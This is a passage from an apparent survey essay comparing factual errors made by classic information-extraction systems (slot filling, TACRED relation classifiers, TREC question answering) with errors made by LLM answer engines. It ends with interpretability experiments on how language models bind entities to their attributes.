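| Every string of words within a noun phrase | 97% | 54 million |
| Names only | 90% | 562,000 |
| Names of the right type | 88% | 109,000 |
| Names sharing a sentence with the queried entity, using full coreference | 80% | 49,000 |
| The same, using simple name matching | 76% | 29,000 |
| The same, using no coreference | 64% | 18,000 |

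The last three rows are alternatives. If any step drops an answer, later steps cannot recover it, because they only choose among the remaining candidates.

The name tagger caused most of the loss in the second row. It missed 25 answers entirely and tagged only part of another 13. The type filter lowered recall by only two points, and those losses also came from the tagger, which had given the names the wrong type.

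Coreference mattered more. Even with a good coreference system, 8% of the answers were lost because the system could not connect them to the queried person or organisation within one sentence. Pronouns caused 13 of these losses and descriptive nouns caused nine. Without any coreference, a further 16% were lost. Many of those answers needed only a link between two forms of a name, so a few simple rules recovered three quarters of them.

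One of the rules treats two names as the same if their last words match. In the passage about the Alder Clinic, it would merge Anna Keller with Marta Keller. Pink and colleagues measured the rule's effect on recall and on the number of candidates, but not how many people it mistakes for someone else.

The filters also explain only part of the problem. After filtering, 80% of the answers could still be found, but the best system of 2013 had a recall of 33%. The two figures come from different years and cover different slots, and real systems also have to find the documents. Still, the gap suggests that systems lost many answers when searching for documents or choosing among candidates.

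### Wrong answers of the right shape

Neither of these studies examines false answers closely, so the reports of individual teams are more useful for those. *TCAR at TAC-KBP 2009* (Schone, Goldschen et al., 2009) describes two slot-filling systems that a team at the US Department of Defense built in a few weeks. One turned each slot into a question ("Who is the husband of E?") and nearly always gave an answer. The other answered only when it had extracted a relation that supported the answer.

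For the organisation "China News Agency", the question-based system listed five founders, including Paul Julius Reuter, who founded Reuters. Its list of political and religious affiliations included "Communist Party", "Buddhism", "spirituality" and "worship". Many of the answers had what the team called the right "shape", but the assessors accepted only the slots that the system had left empty. A type constraint would have removed "worship" as a political party but kept Reuter as a founder.

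The cautious system gave 12 answers in the whole evaluation, and seven were right. Its overall score was 0.587, compared with 0.216 for the question-based system and a median of 0.461. Most slots had no answer in the documents, and systems earned credit for leaving them empty. According to Schone and colleagues, a system that never answered anything would have won.

The team also took part in entity linking, where ambiguous names caused many of its errors. Its system always linked "The Lions" to a pair of Canadian mountains, even where the text meant the Detroit Lions, an American football team, because the entry for the mountains repeated the name more often. This name alone lowered the team's score by one percentage point. Without single-word names such as "UT", the score would have been about seven points higher.

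An earlier version of the team's question-answering software conflated people who shared a surname, because it filed full names under the surname. A mention of Robert Smith also counted as a mention of John Smith. The team changed this for the evaluation, but on the last day it introduced a new error with a line of code meant to remove the plural "s" from answers. The code removed the first "s" instead, so the system reported people's nationality as "Chinee" and "Taiwanee".

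### Relations that classifiers confuse

Researchers often test relation classification on TACRED, a collection of about 106,000 sentences from the KBP evaluations, each with a marked pair of entities. Crowd workers labelled each example with one of 41 relations or "no relation", which applies to about 80% of them.

By 2020 the best systems had an F1 of about 71% on TACRED, and progress seemed to have slowed. Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020), in *TACRED Revisited*, asked how many of the remaining errors were due to wrong labels. They ran 49 models and selected the examples that at least half got wrong. Trained linguists then checked the labels of these examples and changed about half of them. The original crowd workers had read a sentence about Alan Gross's arrest at Havana airport as evidence that he lived in Havana. They had also missed the family relation in a sentence that called Benjamin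 Chertoff the cousin of Michael Chertoff.

Correcting the labels raised the models' average F1 on the test set from 62.1% to 70.1%, so about a fifth of the apparent model error was annotation error.

This share could be somewhat too high or too low. The linguists mostly checked examples that the models had failed, where corrections can easily raise the models' scores. They also changed about 9% of the labels in a control group of easy examples, where corrections could lower the scores. Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021), in *Re-TACRED*, avoided this problem by having the whole collection relabelled, and found 23.9% of the original labels incorrect. TACRED's creators had checked 300 examples and found only 6.7% wrong.

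After the corrections, the models' most common answer was still wrong for 1,017 of the test examples the linguists had checked. Two annotators sorted these errors by cause.

| Error | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation overlooked | 646 | No cause of death found in a sentence that reports a suicide |
| Wrong argument | 109 | Bruno's wife becomes the wife of someone else in the sentence |
| Inference the guidelines forbid | 96 | A charity's spokesperson counts as one of its top employees |
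| Context ignored | 52 | "a mother of five" is five years old |
| Distracting words | 35 | A man who secures money from a company becomes its employee |
| Wrong entity type | 31 | An "independent" journalist has "independent" as his religion |
| Arguments reversed | 25 | A father becomes his son's child |
| Wrong span | 12 | Part of an organisation's name counts as the organisation |
| Negation or speculation ignored | 11 | A man who hopes to be an astronaut is one |

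Overlooked relations are again the largest group, but in 371 cases the models did name a relation. In 134 of these (36%), the sentence stated that relation, but between other people or things, or in the opposite direction. In the example with Bruno's wife, the model attached a fact about one man to another person, which is much the same result as entity conflation.

Alt and colleagues also looked for groups of examples with unusually high error rates across the whole test set. Two groups accounted for most of the remaining errors:

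- Relations between a person and a place, such as city of residence, country of residence and origin. Texts often express them in similar words, and the labels may differ only in whether the place is a city or a country.
- Relations between two things of the same type, such as parent and child, or parent company and subsidiary. The types of the two names give no clue here, so the model has to rely on the wording.

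To test whether the models used the wording, the researchers deleted parts of the sentences. On pairs of the same type, SpanBERT, which was not given the names, had an F1 of 89.2%. This fell to 58.2% when they deleted the words before the first name and after the second. KnowBERT, which was given the names and had been trained on facts from Wikipedia, fell only from 89.4% to 83.8%. It may have recognised some of the people and companies and relied partly on facts it had already learned.

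### Relations in the text's own words

Open information extraction has no fixed list of relations to confuse, but it makes other errors. The 2011 paper on ReVerb, an open extractor, describes two of them. An incoherent extraction has a relation phrase that makes no sense, usually because the system has joined words from different parts of a sentence. From "The clinic that Keller founded employs Ott", it might produce (clinic, founded employs, Ott). An uninformative extraction leaves out important information. "Keller reached an agreement with the city" becomes (Keller, reached, an agreement), which is true but almost useless because it omits the city.

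Assessors can't mark an incoherent triple as true or false, because it has no clear meaning. They may mark an uninformative triple as correct, so precision alone can make an open extractor look better than it is.

### Right, inexact and unsupported

Partly right answers were also a problem in question answering. From 1999 the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), another NIST series, tested systems that answered short factual questions from a fixed collection of news articles. Systems had to support each answer with the identifier of a document from the collection. Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* defines the four verdicts that assessors could give by 2002. Suppose the question is "Who directs the Alder Clinic?"

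| TREC verdict | Meaning | Example | Verdict in KBP 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | The answer is wrong or does not respond to the question | "Anna Keller" | Wrong |
| Not supported | The answer is right, but the document does not support it | "Marta Keller", with a page that mentions only Anna | Wrong |
| Not exact | The answer is right and supported, but has too many words or too few | "Marta Keller has directed it" | Inexact |
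| Correct | The answer is right, exact and supported | "Marta Keller", with the passage about her | Correct, or redundant if the database already had it |

If several things shared a name, an answer also had to be about the famous one unless the question indicated otherwise. For example, a fact about the Taj Mahal casino did not answer a question about "the Taj Mahal".

In 2013, the KBP assessors had no separate verdict for unsupported answers. They checked support first and marked an answer wrong if the text around the cited passage did not justify it, so the published scores don't show how many of the answers marked wrong were true.

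As in slot filling, an answer could be supported by its document and still be false. Assessors in the 2000 round accepted such answers, according to NIST's *TREC-9 Track Evaluation*.

These verdicts depended partly on who was judging. In 2002, three assessors judged each answer independently. Voorhees's *Evaluating the Evaluation* (2003) reports that they disagreed on 1,886 of 15,948 answers, or 11.8%. The overall rate was low because most answers were obviously wrong. Among the 3,725 that at least one assessor did not reject outright, they disagreed on about half.

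Many disputes concerned exactness. Some assessors accepted "Kidman" as the name of Tom Cruise's wife, while others insisted on "Nicole Kidman". In 606 of the disputed cases, about a third, at least one assessor chose "not supported" and another did not, although all were trained and had the document in front of them. The disagreements hardly changed the ranking of the systems, which was what the organisers needed, but they make any exact rate of unsupported answers doubtful.

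Some questions had no answer in the collection, and systems were supposed to return "NIL" for these. In 2004 this applied to 22 of 230 factual questions. The most accurate system answered 77% of all the questions correctly but recognised only 12 of the 22. IBM's best system never returned NIL.

### Finding the answer first and the document second

Some TREC teams looked for answers on the web because it repeated facts in many forms, while a fixed collection might contain a fact only once, in an awkward sentence. They then searched the official collection for a document to go with each answer. Researchers call this second step answer projection, and it was often harder than finding the answer.

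Brill, Lin and colleagues, in *Data-Intensive Question Answering*, describe AskMSR, a system that Microsoft Research entered in 2001. It worked like this:

1. It rewrote the question as the beginning or end of a likely answer. "When was Abraham Lincoln born?" became "Abraham Lincoln was born on".
2. It sent these phrases to Google and collected the short summaries of the results, without opening the pages.
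3. It counted the words and short phrases that appeared next to the search phrase. It gave more weight to those found with the more specific searches and to those of the expected type.
4. It joined overlapping pieces into longer answers and kept the best four.
5. It searched the TREC collection for the words of the question together with each answer, and usually cited the first document it found.

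Nothing in the last step checked whether the document supported the answer. The search did not even require the document to contain the answer.

TREC gave AskMSR a lenient score, which counted any right answer, and a strict score, which counted a right answer only if a document supported it. Systems could give five ranked answers to each question. They earned 1 point if the first answer was right, 1/2 if the first right answer was ranked second, 1/3 if it was ranked third, and so on. AskMSR averaged 0.434 on the lenient score and 0.347 on the strict one.

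AskMSR had a right answer among its five answers for 60.0% of the questions, but a right answer with a supporting document for only 50.8%. So for about 15% of the questions it answered correctly, it never paired a right answer with a document that supported it. Brill and colleagues call matching answers to supporting documents one of the system's biggest weaknesses. They built the whole TREC entry in two weeks, so a more careful method would probably have done better.

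Some of these failures occurred because web answers were more recent than the articles in the collection. When asked for the governor of Alaska, AskMSR answered Tony Knowles, who held the office in 2001. The expected answer was Steve Cowper, governor in 1989. Knowles was the current governor, but the system had no document to support that answer.

Projection remained common. By 2002 most TREC systems used the web in some way. Some projected web answers onto the collection, while others found answers in the collection and checked them on the web. In *Prism*, Wu (2003) built a separate projection system at MIT to combine the web's broad coverage with the accuracy of a small, reliable source.

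Slot-filling systems had the same difficulty ten years later. In 2013 Surdeanu rescored every system without checking its evidence. Stanford's best run, which had taken answers from documents outside the official collection, gained 4.5 points of F1. A system from the University of Texas, which inferred facts that no text stated, gained four points. Part of the gain is an artefact, because the relaxed scoring treated identical job titles at different companies as the same answer. Even the human annotators gained about two points under the relaxed scoring.

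Surdeanu also tried a milder version of the scoring, which ignored the exact passage but still required the right document. Most systems gained less than one point. Once a system had found a supporting document, it could usually point to the right sentences in it.

### Extractors that learn from their own mistakes

Labelling examples by hand is expensive, so many teams let their systems produce their own training data. In one method, called bootstrapping, the developer supplies a few known pairs, such as people and their employers. The system looks for phrases that connect these pairs in the text, uses the phrases to find new pairs, and uses the new pairs to find more phrases.

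Systems that learn new phrases from the facts they have already extracted can suffer from semantic drift. For example, a system may learn from "Marta Keller of the Alder Clinic" that "X of Y" connects employees with employers. The same phrase matches "Paul Ott of Vienna", so the system records Vienna as Ott's employer. In the next round, it looks for other phrases that connect Ott with Vienna and finds "was born in". From then on, it reports people's birthplaces as their employers. A type constraint would stop this error because a city is the wrong type of employer, but it wouldn't stop the system from mistaking "a patient of the Alder Clinic" for an employee, since the clinic is a valid employer.

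Two teams used bootstrapped patterns in the 2010 slot-filling evaluation. Min and Grishman, whose university fielded one of the teams, warn that the method must be used carefully to prevent drift.

An experiment by Pink and colleagues suggests what happens without that care. To find the most answers bootstrapping could reach, they switched off every safeguard and let each label spread to all pairs connected by the same grammatical pattern. After one round, the system had 7,665 candidates, which included 24% of the correct answers. After the fourth, it had 37,797, which included 39%. The share of candidates that were right fell from roughly one in 60 to one in 180. A real system would rank its candidates and discard most of them, so these figures exaggerate the problem, but they show how quickly wrong pairs can outnumber the right ones.

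Bootstrapping could work well with safeguards. A team from Beijing that learned patterns this way had the fourth-best score in the 2013 evaluation, with a precision of 39%.

Another method, distant supervision, starts from an existing database. If the database lists Paul Ott as Marta Keller's husband, the system treats sentences that mention both of them as examples of how people write about marriage, including one that says they opened a new ward together. According to Alt and colleagues, a 2010 study by Riedel, Yao and McCallum found that about 31% of the labels produced this way were wrong. These errors teach the system false patterns, though they do not necessarily build up from round to round as in bootstrapping. Even so, the most successful systems of 2013 combined distant supervision with hand-written rules.

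## Matching the two sets of errors

Before Google brought AI Overviews to all its US users in 2024, researchers had begun to classify errors in machine-written text by which part of the fact is wrong. Extraction researchers had long classified errors in triples in much the same way. Two of the newer schemes, FRANK and FAVA, have several successors and are convenient for matching the terms the two fields use for errors.

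### FRANK and FAVA

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, designed their scheme for automatic summaries of news articles. Drawing on the linguistic theory of frame semantics, it treats a statement as a predicate (an event or relation) with participants and circumstances such as time and place. The source article counts as the truth. In these examples, adapted from the paper, the article reports that the US drug regulator, the FDA, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak.

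| FRANK type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The event or relation | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine in 2019. |
| Entity | A main participant or its attributes | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. |
| Circumstance | Time, place, manner and the like | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014. |
| Coreference | A pronoun or other reference | "They" expect no COVID-19 vaccine this year, but the summary has not mentioned any scientists. |
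| Discourse link | The order or causal link between statements | Scientists hold successful trials first and sequence the virus's DNA afterwards. |
| Out of article | The article does not contain the information | China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. |
| Grammatical | The sentence is too garbled to mean anything | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started." |

Crowd workers applied the scheme to 2,250 summaries, and only about 1% of the errors fitted none of the seven types. But the workers often disagreed about the type. For sentences that all three workers considered wrong, their agreement on the type had a kappa of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

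FAVA is for chatbot answers that have no source article. In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) compared such answers with relevant web pages. They define an entity error as one that can be corrected by changing a single entity, and a relation error as a wrong verb, preposition or adjective connecting the entities. A "contradictory" error can be fixed only by rewriting or deleting the whole statement. The other three types are invented things, subjective opinions and claims that no page confirms or refutes. Two students labelled each answer, and they agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error and 60.3% of the time on the exact type.

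Some of this disagreement is probably unavoidable. The false sentence "Marta Keller founded the Alder Clinic" can be corrected by replacing "Marta" with "Anna", which makes it an entity error, or by replacing "founded" with "directs", which makes it a relation error. Annotators can't tell from the sentence how the system went wrong, so the label depends on which correction they have in mind.

The schemes also classify some errors differently. FAVA's example of a relation error is a statement that the footballer Lionel Messi acquired the club PSG, when in fact PSG acquired Messi. FRANK counts reversed participants as entity errors, while Alt and colleagues' study of relation classifiers put reversed arguments in a separate class.

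### Schemes of 2025 and 2026

Later schemes have redrawn these boundaries again. *FRED* (2025), which covers answers about finance, merges FAVA's invented, subjective and unverifiable types because their criteria were too vague, and adds temporal and numerical errors. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) keeps wrong numbers under entity errors. *HAD* (2025) puts confusion between time periods, individuals or events in one class. A wrong date of birth is therefore an entity error in FAVA, a temporal error in *FRED* and probably a circumstance error in FRANK. *HAD* may not distinguish it from a mix-up of two people.

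Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, extended FRANK with subtler errors. They had language models spoil correct text in nine ways, three of which resemble errors in extraction:

- Merging sentences gives one subject the actions of two. The Keller passage could become "Anna Keller founded the Alder Clinic in 1998 and has directed it since 2011". Bai and colleagues class this as a coreference error.
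- Modifying predictions turns speculation into fact, so that a company which forecast growth has grown. This is a predicate error.
- Compressing phrases removes a necessary detail, for example by shortening "net revenue attributable to the parent company" to "net revenue". This is an entity error.

*Where did you get that?* (2025) applies FRANK's types to the passages that a summary cites, which is closer to what a reader of an AI Overview can check. A true statement then counts as an out-of-article error if its citation points to the wrong passage. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of errors in Arabic answers, labels stretches of text because one answer can contain both a wrong entity and an invented source.

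Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, compared FRANK, FAVA and many other schemes and found recurring similarities, which they called "many-to-many rather than exact equivalences". The same caution applies to a comparison with extraction.

### Table of correspondences

| Error | Name in answer engines | Name in extraction | How alike | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity conflation | Entity misbinding | Failed entity linking or coreference, wrong argument | Close | The engine leaves no record of the step that failed. |
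| Relation conflation | Predicate or relation error | Wrong relation, incorrect role | Close for swapped relations, loose for merged ones | A fixed list has no merged relations. |
| Type violation | No common name | Wrong entity type | Loose | Wrong answers from engines usually have the right type. |
| Wrong time | Temporal misalignment, circumstance error | Outdated answer | Partial | A plain triple has no place for a date. |
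| Lost qualifier | Qualifier binding | Negation or speculation ignored | Close | A sentence has room for the qualifier. |
| Missed evidence | Retrieval failure, search coverage gap | Missing filler, low recall | Close in cause, loose in result | An extractor leaves a gap, while an engine may answer anyway. |
| Source divergence | Source divergence | Often no error, sometimes a wrong slot | Partial | Slot-filling assessors judged an answer by its own document. |
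| Source misattribution | Miscited claim, insufficient citation | "Not supported", failed answer projection | Close | An engine can also invent a link. |
| False source | Faithful answer from a false page | Counted as correct | Close in behaviour | Anyone can add a page to the web. |

### Close matches

Entity conflation is the closest match between the two sets of errors. Both kinds of system attach a true fact to the wrong person or thing, often where the text contains similar names or a pronoun. An extraction researcher would probably agree with Bai and colleagues that merging two subjects is a coreference problem.

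However, the answer-engine label covers several extraction errors. "Anna Keller married Paul Ott" could come from a mistake in entity linking, coreference or relation classification. The error about Bruno's wife in the study by Alt and colleagues is an example of the last. All three would count as entity misbinding in the scheme that Suzgun and colleagues used for chatbots.

Relation conflation closely matches a classic extraction error only when the system swaps one stated relation for another. Merging two relations into a new one is only loosely similar to an error in open information extraction, where extractors before ReVerb sometimes joined words from different parts of a sentence into an incoherent relation phrase. An assessor could easily spot that incoherence, but a language model's merged relation can read perfectly well.

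Relation extractors and answer engines both lose qualifiers in similar ways. A relation classifier labeled a man who hoped to become an astronaut as an astronaut, and a chatbot may report a proposed law as enacted. An extractor should output nothing if its list has no relation for hoping to be something, whereas an answer engine could have kept the word "proposed". Even the answer key of Suzgun and colleagues lost some qualifiers. For example, an article gave a figure as "more than 34%", but Gemini 3 Flash wrote the multiple-choice option as "34%".

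Source misattribution corresponds to the TREC verdict "not supported". AskMSR lost points to this verdict because it looked for documents only after finding its answers. Hirsch, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, found a similar problem in AI-Q, a research system in which several agents pass information to one another. They checked each agent's output against that agent's input. The orchestrator, which coordinates the other agents, introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes, so the system often had material to rely on but didn't cite it properly.

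Some schemes now separate a bad citation from an unsupported claim. *GANDR* (2026), a system for legal answers, has an automatic check that labels claims as supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited. Two annotators with legal training checked 148 of its verdicts. 80% of the claims it flagged as needing attention did need it, but the paper treats the exact label as advisory.

An apparent source error can also be an entity or relation error. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines papers that AI research agents wrote about their own experiments. Of 53 numbers without proper support, 47 were in the agents' files but belonged to a different experiment, metric, run or statistic. The paper calls these "wrong source" errors, but in slot filling they would be real values in the wrong slot or attached to the wrong entity.

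### Partial and loose matches

Answer engines and extractors can miss evidence for similar reasons. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) has an error class for agents that rely on short search snippets instead of opening the pages. AskMSR relied on snippets by design in 2001. But an extractor that finds nothing normally leaves the slot empty, while research agents sometimes fill the gap with text only loosely based on what they found. Question-answering systems at TREC did something similar, and IBM's best system in 2004 never reported that a question had no answer. Systems may therefore fill gaps partly because they are asked a question.

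A wrong time is hard to express as a triple. The triple (Tony Knowles, governor of, Alaska) was correct in 2001, when AskMSR produced it, but the TREC question came with articles from 1989. Suzgun and colleagues suspect that they undercounted such errors because many fall under source divergence, for example when a chatbot confuses the date of an event with the date of its publication. A language model can also get the order of two dates wrong, which an extractor that only stores the dates cannot do. Leung and colleagues collected an answer in which a company that changed its board in December 2021 did so "earlier" than one that changed its board in October 2021.

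Type violations are much easier to find in extraction records than in reports on answer engines. The closest case from a language model is the answer about Q. Ruiz, which gave a right to appeal instead of a prison sentence. More typically, a wrong answer has the right type. For example, Leung and colleagues asked their system where the company Retail Emporium was listed. The documents did not contain the answer, but the system named the New York Stock Exchange because irrelevant passages mentioned New York.

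Only some cases of source divergence would have counted as errors in slot filling. Assessors judged an answer by the document it cited, so if two reliable documents gave different figures for the same thing, either could be marked correct. An answer could still be wrong if its figure measured something else. The BBC reported that US tariff revenue had reached $240 billion in 2025. Gemini 3 Pro answered $320 billion, a figure that one of its sources gave for customs and excise duties together. A strict assessor would probably have marked this wrong, since excise duties are not tariffs.

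When a source is false, both kinds of system repeat its claims. Organisers of slot-filling evaluations had no reason to count this as an error because they were testing how well a system extracted information from its documents. They also fixed the document collection in advance, so nobody could write a page to influence a particular answer.

### Errors on one side only

A slot-filling query named a person or organisation and made no claim that could be false. Questions to an answer engine often include claims, and Suzgun and colleagues argue that chatbots tend to accept the user's account of events and then look for information consistent with it. TREC questions could wrongly presuppose that the collection contained an answer, but that is a much weaker false premise than a user's statement that a living person has died.

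Classic extractors with hand-written rules also had no general knowledge that could override a text, whereas a language model has plenty. In the study by Leung and colleagues, the model was asked for a company's total liabilities at the end of 2019, which its documents did not give. It added and subtracted other sums, such as the cost of an acquisition, and arrived at $85 million. The difference between the two fields is less clear for newer extractors. KnowBERT, which had learned facts from Wikipedia, still classified relations well after researchers deleted much of the wording around the names.

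Invented links are another error with no classic counterpart. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes a citation that fails to support a claim from one whose source does not exist. TREC systems chose their documents from a fixed collection, so even a useless citation normally led to a real article.

Extractors make span errors, such as returning "enrique ruiz, retired" when the answer key has only the name. The extra word would be fine in prose. Cutting too much from a phrase can matter there, but the error is then a lost qualifier, such as "net" in "net revenue". Span errors seem to come more from the task than from the type of system. *Kastor* (2025), which uses small language models to extract facts, has two similar error classes, one for incomplete context and one for larger context. It also has a class for invented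 values that fit the property, such as a year of birth that the text neither states nor implies but that a type constraint would accept.

People also disagree about boundaries when they mark errors in an answer. Belikova and Rykov studied 154 answers in which several annotators had marked the false parts, and scored each annotator's markings against everything the others had marked. The average score was 0.07 when the boundaries had to match exactly and 0.75 when a marking only had to lie inside a region the others had marked. TREC assessors similarly disagreed about whether "Kidman" was a sufficient answer.

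Semantic drift is also an extraction error, because it requires a system that learns from its own output, and an answer engine does not normally retrain itself after each question. Answer engines do have two similar problems. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* attributes many failures to early errors that spread through a long search, but these need not affect the next search. An engine's errors can also return to it through the web, as when the supposed 49ers player posted a screenshot of the AI Overview that described him as one. In bootstrapping, by contrast, the extractor keeps the false patterns it has learned and applies them to every later text.

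### The objection about labels

A sceptic could say that the two sets of errors share only their labels. Any simple factual sentence has something like a subject, a relation and an object, so a mistake in it will affect one of the three, whatever the cause.

Good evidence supports this view. FRANK took its categories from theories of language rather than from studies of extractors. The categories also fit mistakes that people make. For example, slot-filling annotators once gave the year someone bought a small company as the year its successor was founded, which is a relation conflation. The categories even fit deliberate errors. Bai and colleagues and Mishra and colleagues had language models insert errors of a chosen type into correct text, and these errors get the same labels as spontaneous ones even though an instruction caused them.

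Breaking a text into these parts has also become routine. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) describes a program that turns retrieved passages into an entity, a relation and a value, and notes whether each fact is past or current. It then looks for values that conflict. The program can do this with any passage that states a fact, but the model that writes the answer may not handle facts in this form.

The objection is largely right about entity and relation errors. It also applies to source misattribution, since anyone who has to cite sources can cite the wrong one. If two trained students choose the same FAVA type only 60% of the time, a match between labels from two research fields is weak evidence.

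Splitting facts into subject, relation and object explains less well when the errors occur. In FRANK's longer summaries, the more advanced models made fewer errors within single statements, but errors of coreference and of links between statements made up a larger share of their remaining errors. Min and Grishman found a similar pattern in slot filling, where coreference was a more common obstacle than relations stated within one sentence. The split does not predict this pattern. However, the similarity is only suggestive, because FRANK counted false statements while Min and Grishman counted omissions, and connecting sentences may be hard for any reader.

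A better test would give an extractor and an answer engine the same passages and change one feature at a time. Researchers could write a hundred passages like the one about the Kellers, each in two versions, with and without a shared surname. If the shared surname made both systems conflate the two people much more often, the systems would at least have the same weakness. The researchers should also test people under time pressure. If they made the same mistakes on the same passages, the passages would be the more likely explanation.

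Remedies could provide further evidence about the causes of errors. If replacing every pronoun with a full name before the systems process the text reduced entity conflation in both, that would suggest that both had trouble identifying whom the pronouns referred to. A type constraint would reveal less about the cause, because it can reject a city as someone's spouse whatever led to the error.

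## Experiments on how language models mix up facts and sources

Several research groups have changed one thing in what a language model reads, such as introducing a shared name or altering a date, and checked whether the model then makes an error. This is only half of the test that would answer the sceptic, because they didn't give the same passages to a classic extractor. For that side of the comparison, we have to rely on the older systems' records.

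### Passages about people with the same name

In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) gave models passages about different people, places and things that share a name. They started from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles a name can refer to. For each name, they picked two passages with some wording in common, and a language model wrote a question that each passage answers differently. A program then looked for further answers in the other articles on the list. This produced 36,098 questions with about three answers each. About 6% of a sample of 100 had a fault, such as a wrong answer.

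One question asks for the state where Judge Day was born. Wikipedia has three judges of that name, born in Alabama, Rhode Island and Ohio. A good answer names all three and gives each one's state. A program sorted the models' answers into five classes, and its labels agreed well with a human's. These are the shares when the models received only relevant passages, at most five per question:

| Class | Example | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
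|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All three judges by full name, each with a state | 39% | 7% | 33% | 27% | 13% |
| Partial | "William Louis Day was born in Ohio" | 25% | 47% | 42% | 32% | 34% |
| Ambiguous | "Judge Day was born in Ohio" | 12% | 19% | 4% | 15% | 23% |
| Merged | "Judge Day was born in Alabama, Rhode Island, and Ohio" | 21% | 20% | 19% | 21% | 23% |
| No answer | The passages do not contain the information | 3% | 7% | 2% | 5% | 8% |

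A merged answer is the plainest form of entity conflation. For example, given one passage about Senator Felix Grundy and another about Senator Joseph R. Grundy, Llama 2 7B answered that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838.

The models merged entities at almost the same rate, although GPT-4 gave more than five times as many complete answers as GPT-3.5. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced GPT-4's merged answers from 21% to 13% and raised its complete answers to 59%, but hardly changed the other models' merger rates. GPT-4 therefore probably merged some entities because the original prompt did not make clear that the question called for several people.

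Lee and colleagues also gave the models one passage at a time. The models' answers then contained 77–86% of the words in the correct answer, compared with 39–63% when they received the passages together. The models could clearly read each passage, but part of the drop came from leaving people out rather than mixing them up.

The researchers read 600 outputs and found none that swapped facts between two fully named people, such as by giving Felix Joseph's dates and Joseph Felix's. Instead, the models used one ambiguous name for several people. This is more like the case of the Wisconsin graduates named Andrew Johnson than that of the Aachen professor, to whom another man's conviction was attributed by name. The models had an advantage over an answer engine because each passage came with the title of its Wikipedia article, which usually identifies the person, while a web snippet may refer to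 the person only as "she".

All five models are now several generations old. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) put 1,000 of the questions to newer ones. Llama 3.3 70B answered 54.2% correctly, GPT-4o mini 51.5% and Qwen2.5 72B 41.2%. This test was easier than the one on which GPT-4 scored 39%, because an answer passed if it contained every correct answer and no wrong one. The merged answer about Judge Day would have passed, so the higher scores don't establish whether mergers became rarer.

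### How a model keeps two people apart

Researchers can also look for the error inside the model. As a language model reads, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied the activations for short texts, such as one in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To answer which city Bob lives in, the model has to connect Bob with Thailand, not France. Researchers call this connection binding.

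The experiments support a simple mechanism. The model gives Alice and France one internal tag, and Bob and Thailand another. When a question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country with Bob's tag. The tag seems to be a vector (a list of numbers) that the model adds to its representation of the word:

$$\Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $f_A(a)$ represents the attribute, such as Thailand, $b_A(k)$ is the tag of the $k$-th pair, and $\Gamma_A(a,k)$ is the sum the model stores. The people also have tags, which match those of the countries.

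If the model links people to countries by matching their tags, switching the tags should switch the answers, even though the text stays the same. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many texts. To switch the countries' tags, they added this difference to the activations for the first country and subtracted it from those for the second. LLaMA 30B's accuracy fell from 99% to 0% on questions about the first person, and from 100% to 3% on questions about the second. Switching the people's tags instead had the same effect. Switching both sets of tags restored accuracy to 97% and 99%, as expected if only the match between tags matters. Using random vectors instead of the estimated difference had almost no effect.

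A model can represent two people and their countries correctly and still give one person the other's country, because only the connection between person and country is wrong. An extraction pipeline makes the equivalent error when it labels every name correctly but picks the wrong argument for a relation. However, the experiment induced the error deliberately, so it doesn't establish that a broken tag linking person to country is the cause when a model conflates two people on its own. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used another mechanism.

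### More people, blurrier positions

Two pairs are an easy case. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups on nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They found three mechanisms at work together, and separated them with pairs of texts like these:

- Original: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
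- Altered: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

The researchers ran the model on the altered text, copied its activations at the last token, and pasted them into a run on the original text. They did this just before the point where the model retrieves its answer. Each mechanism then predicts a different word.

| Mechanism | What the pasted activations carry over | Predicted answer |
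|---|---|---|
| Positional | "The answer is in the second pair" | Jam |
| Lexical | "The answer belongs to Ann" | Ale |
| Reflexive | A direct pointer to the word "pie" | Pie |
| None | Nothing the model uses | Tea |

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone at the start and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers of Gemma 2 2B, a small model. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the right position, which suggests that the mechanism locates groups there only approximately. This imprecision grew as the list lengthened from three groups to 20. The other two mechanisms are more precise and compensate for much of it.

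Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a formula for the score of the $i$-th candidate, slightly simplified here:

$$Y_i = w_P\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_L\,[i = i_L] + w_R\,[i = i_R]$$

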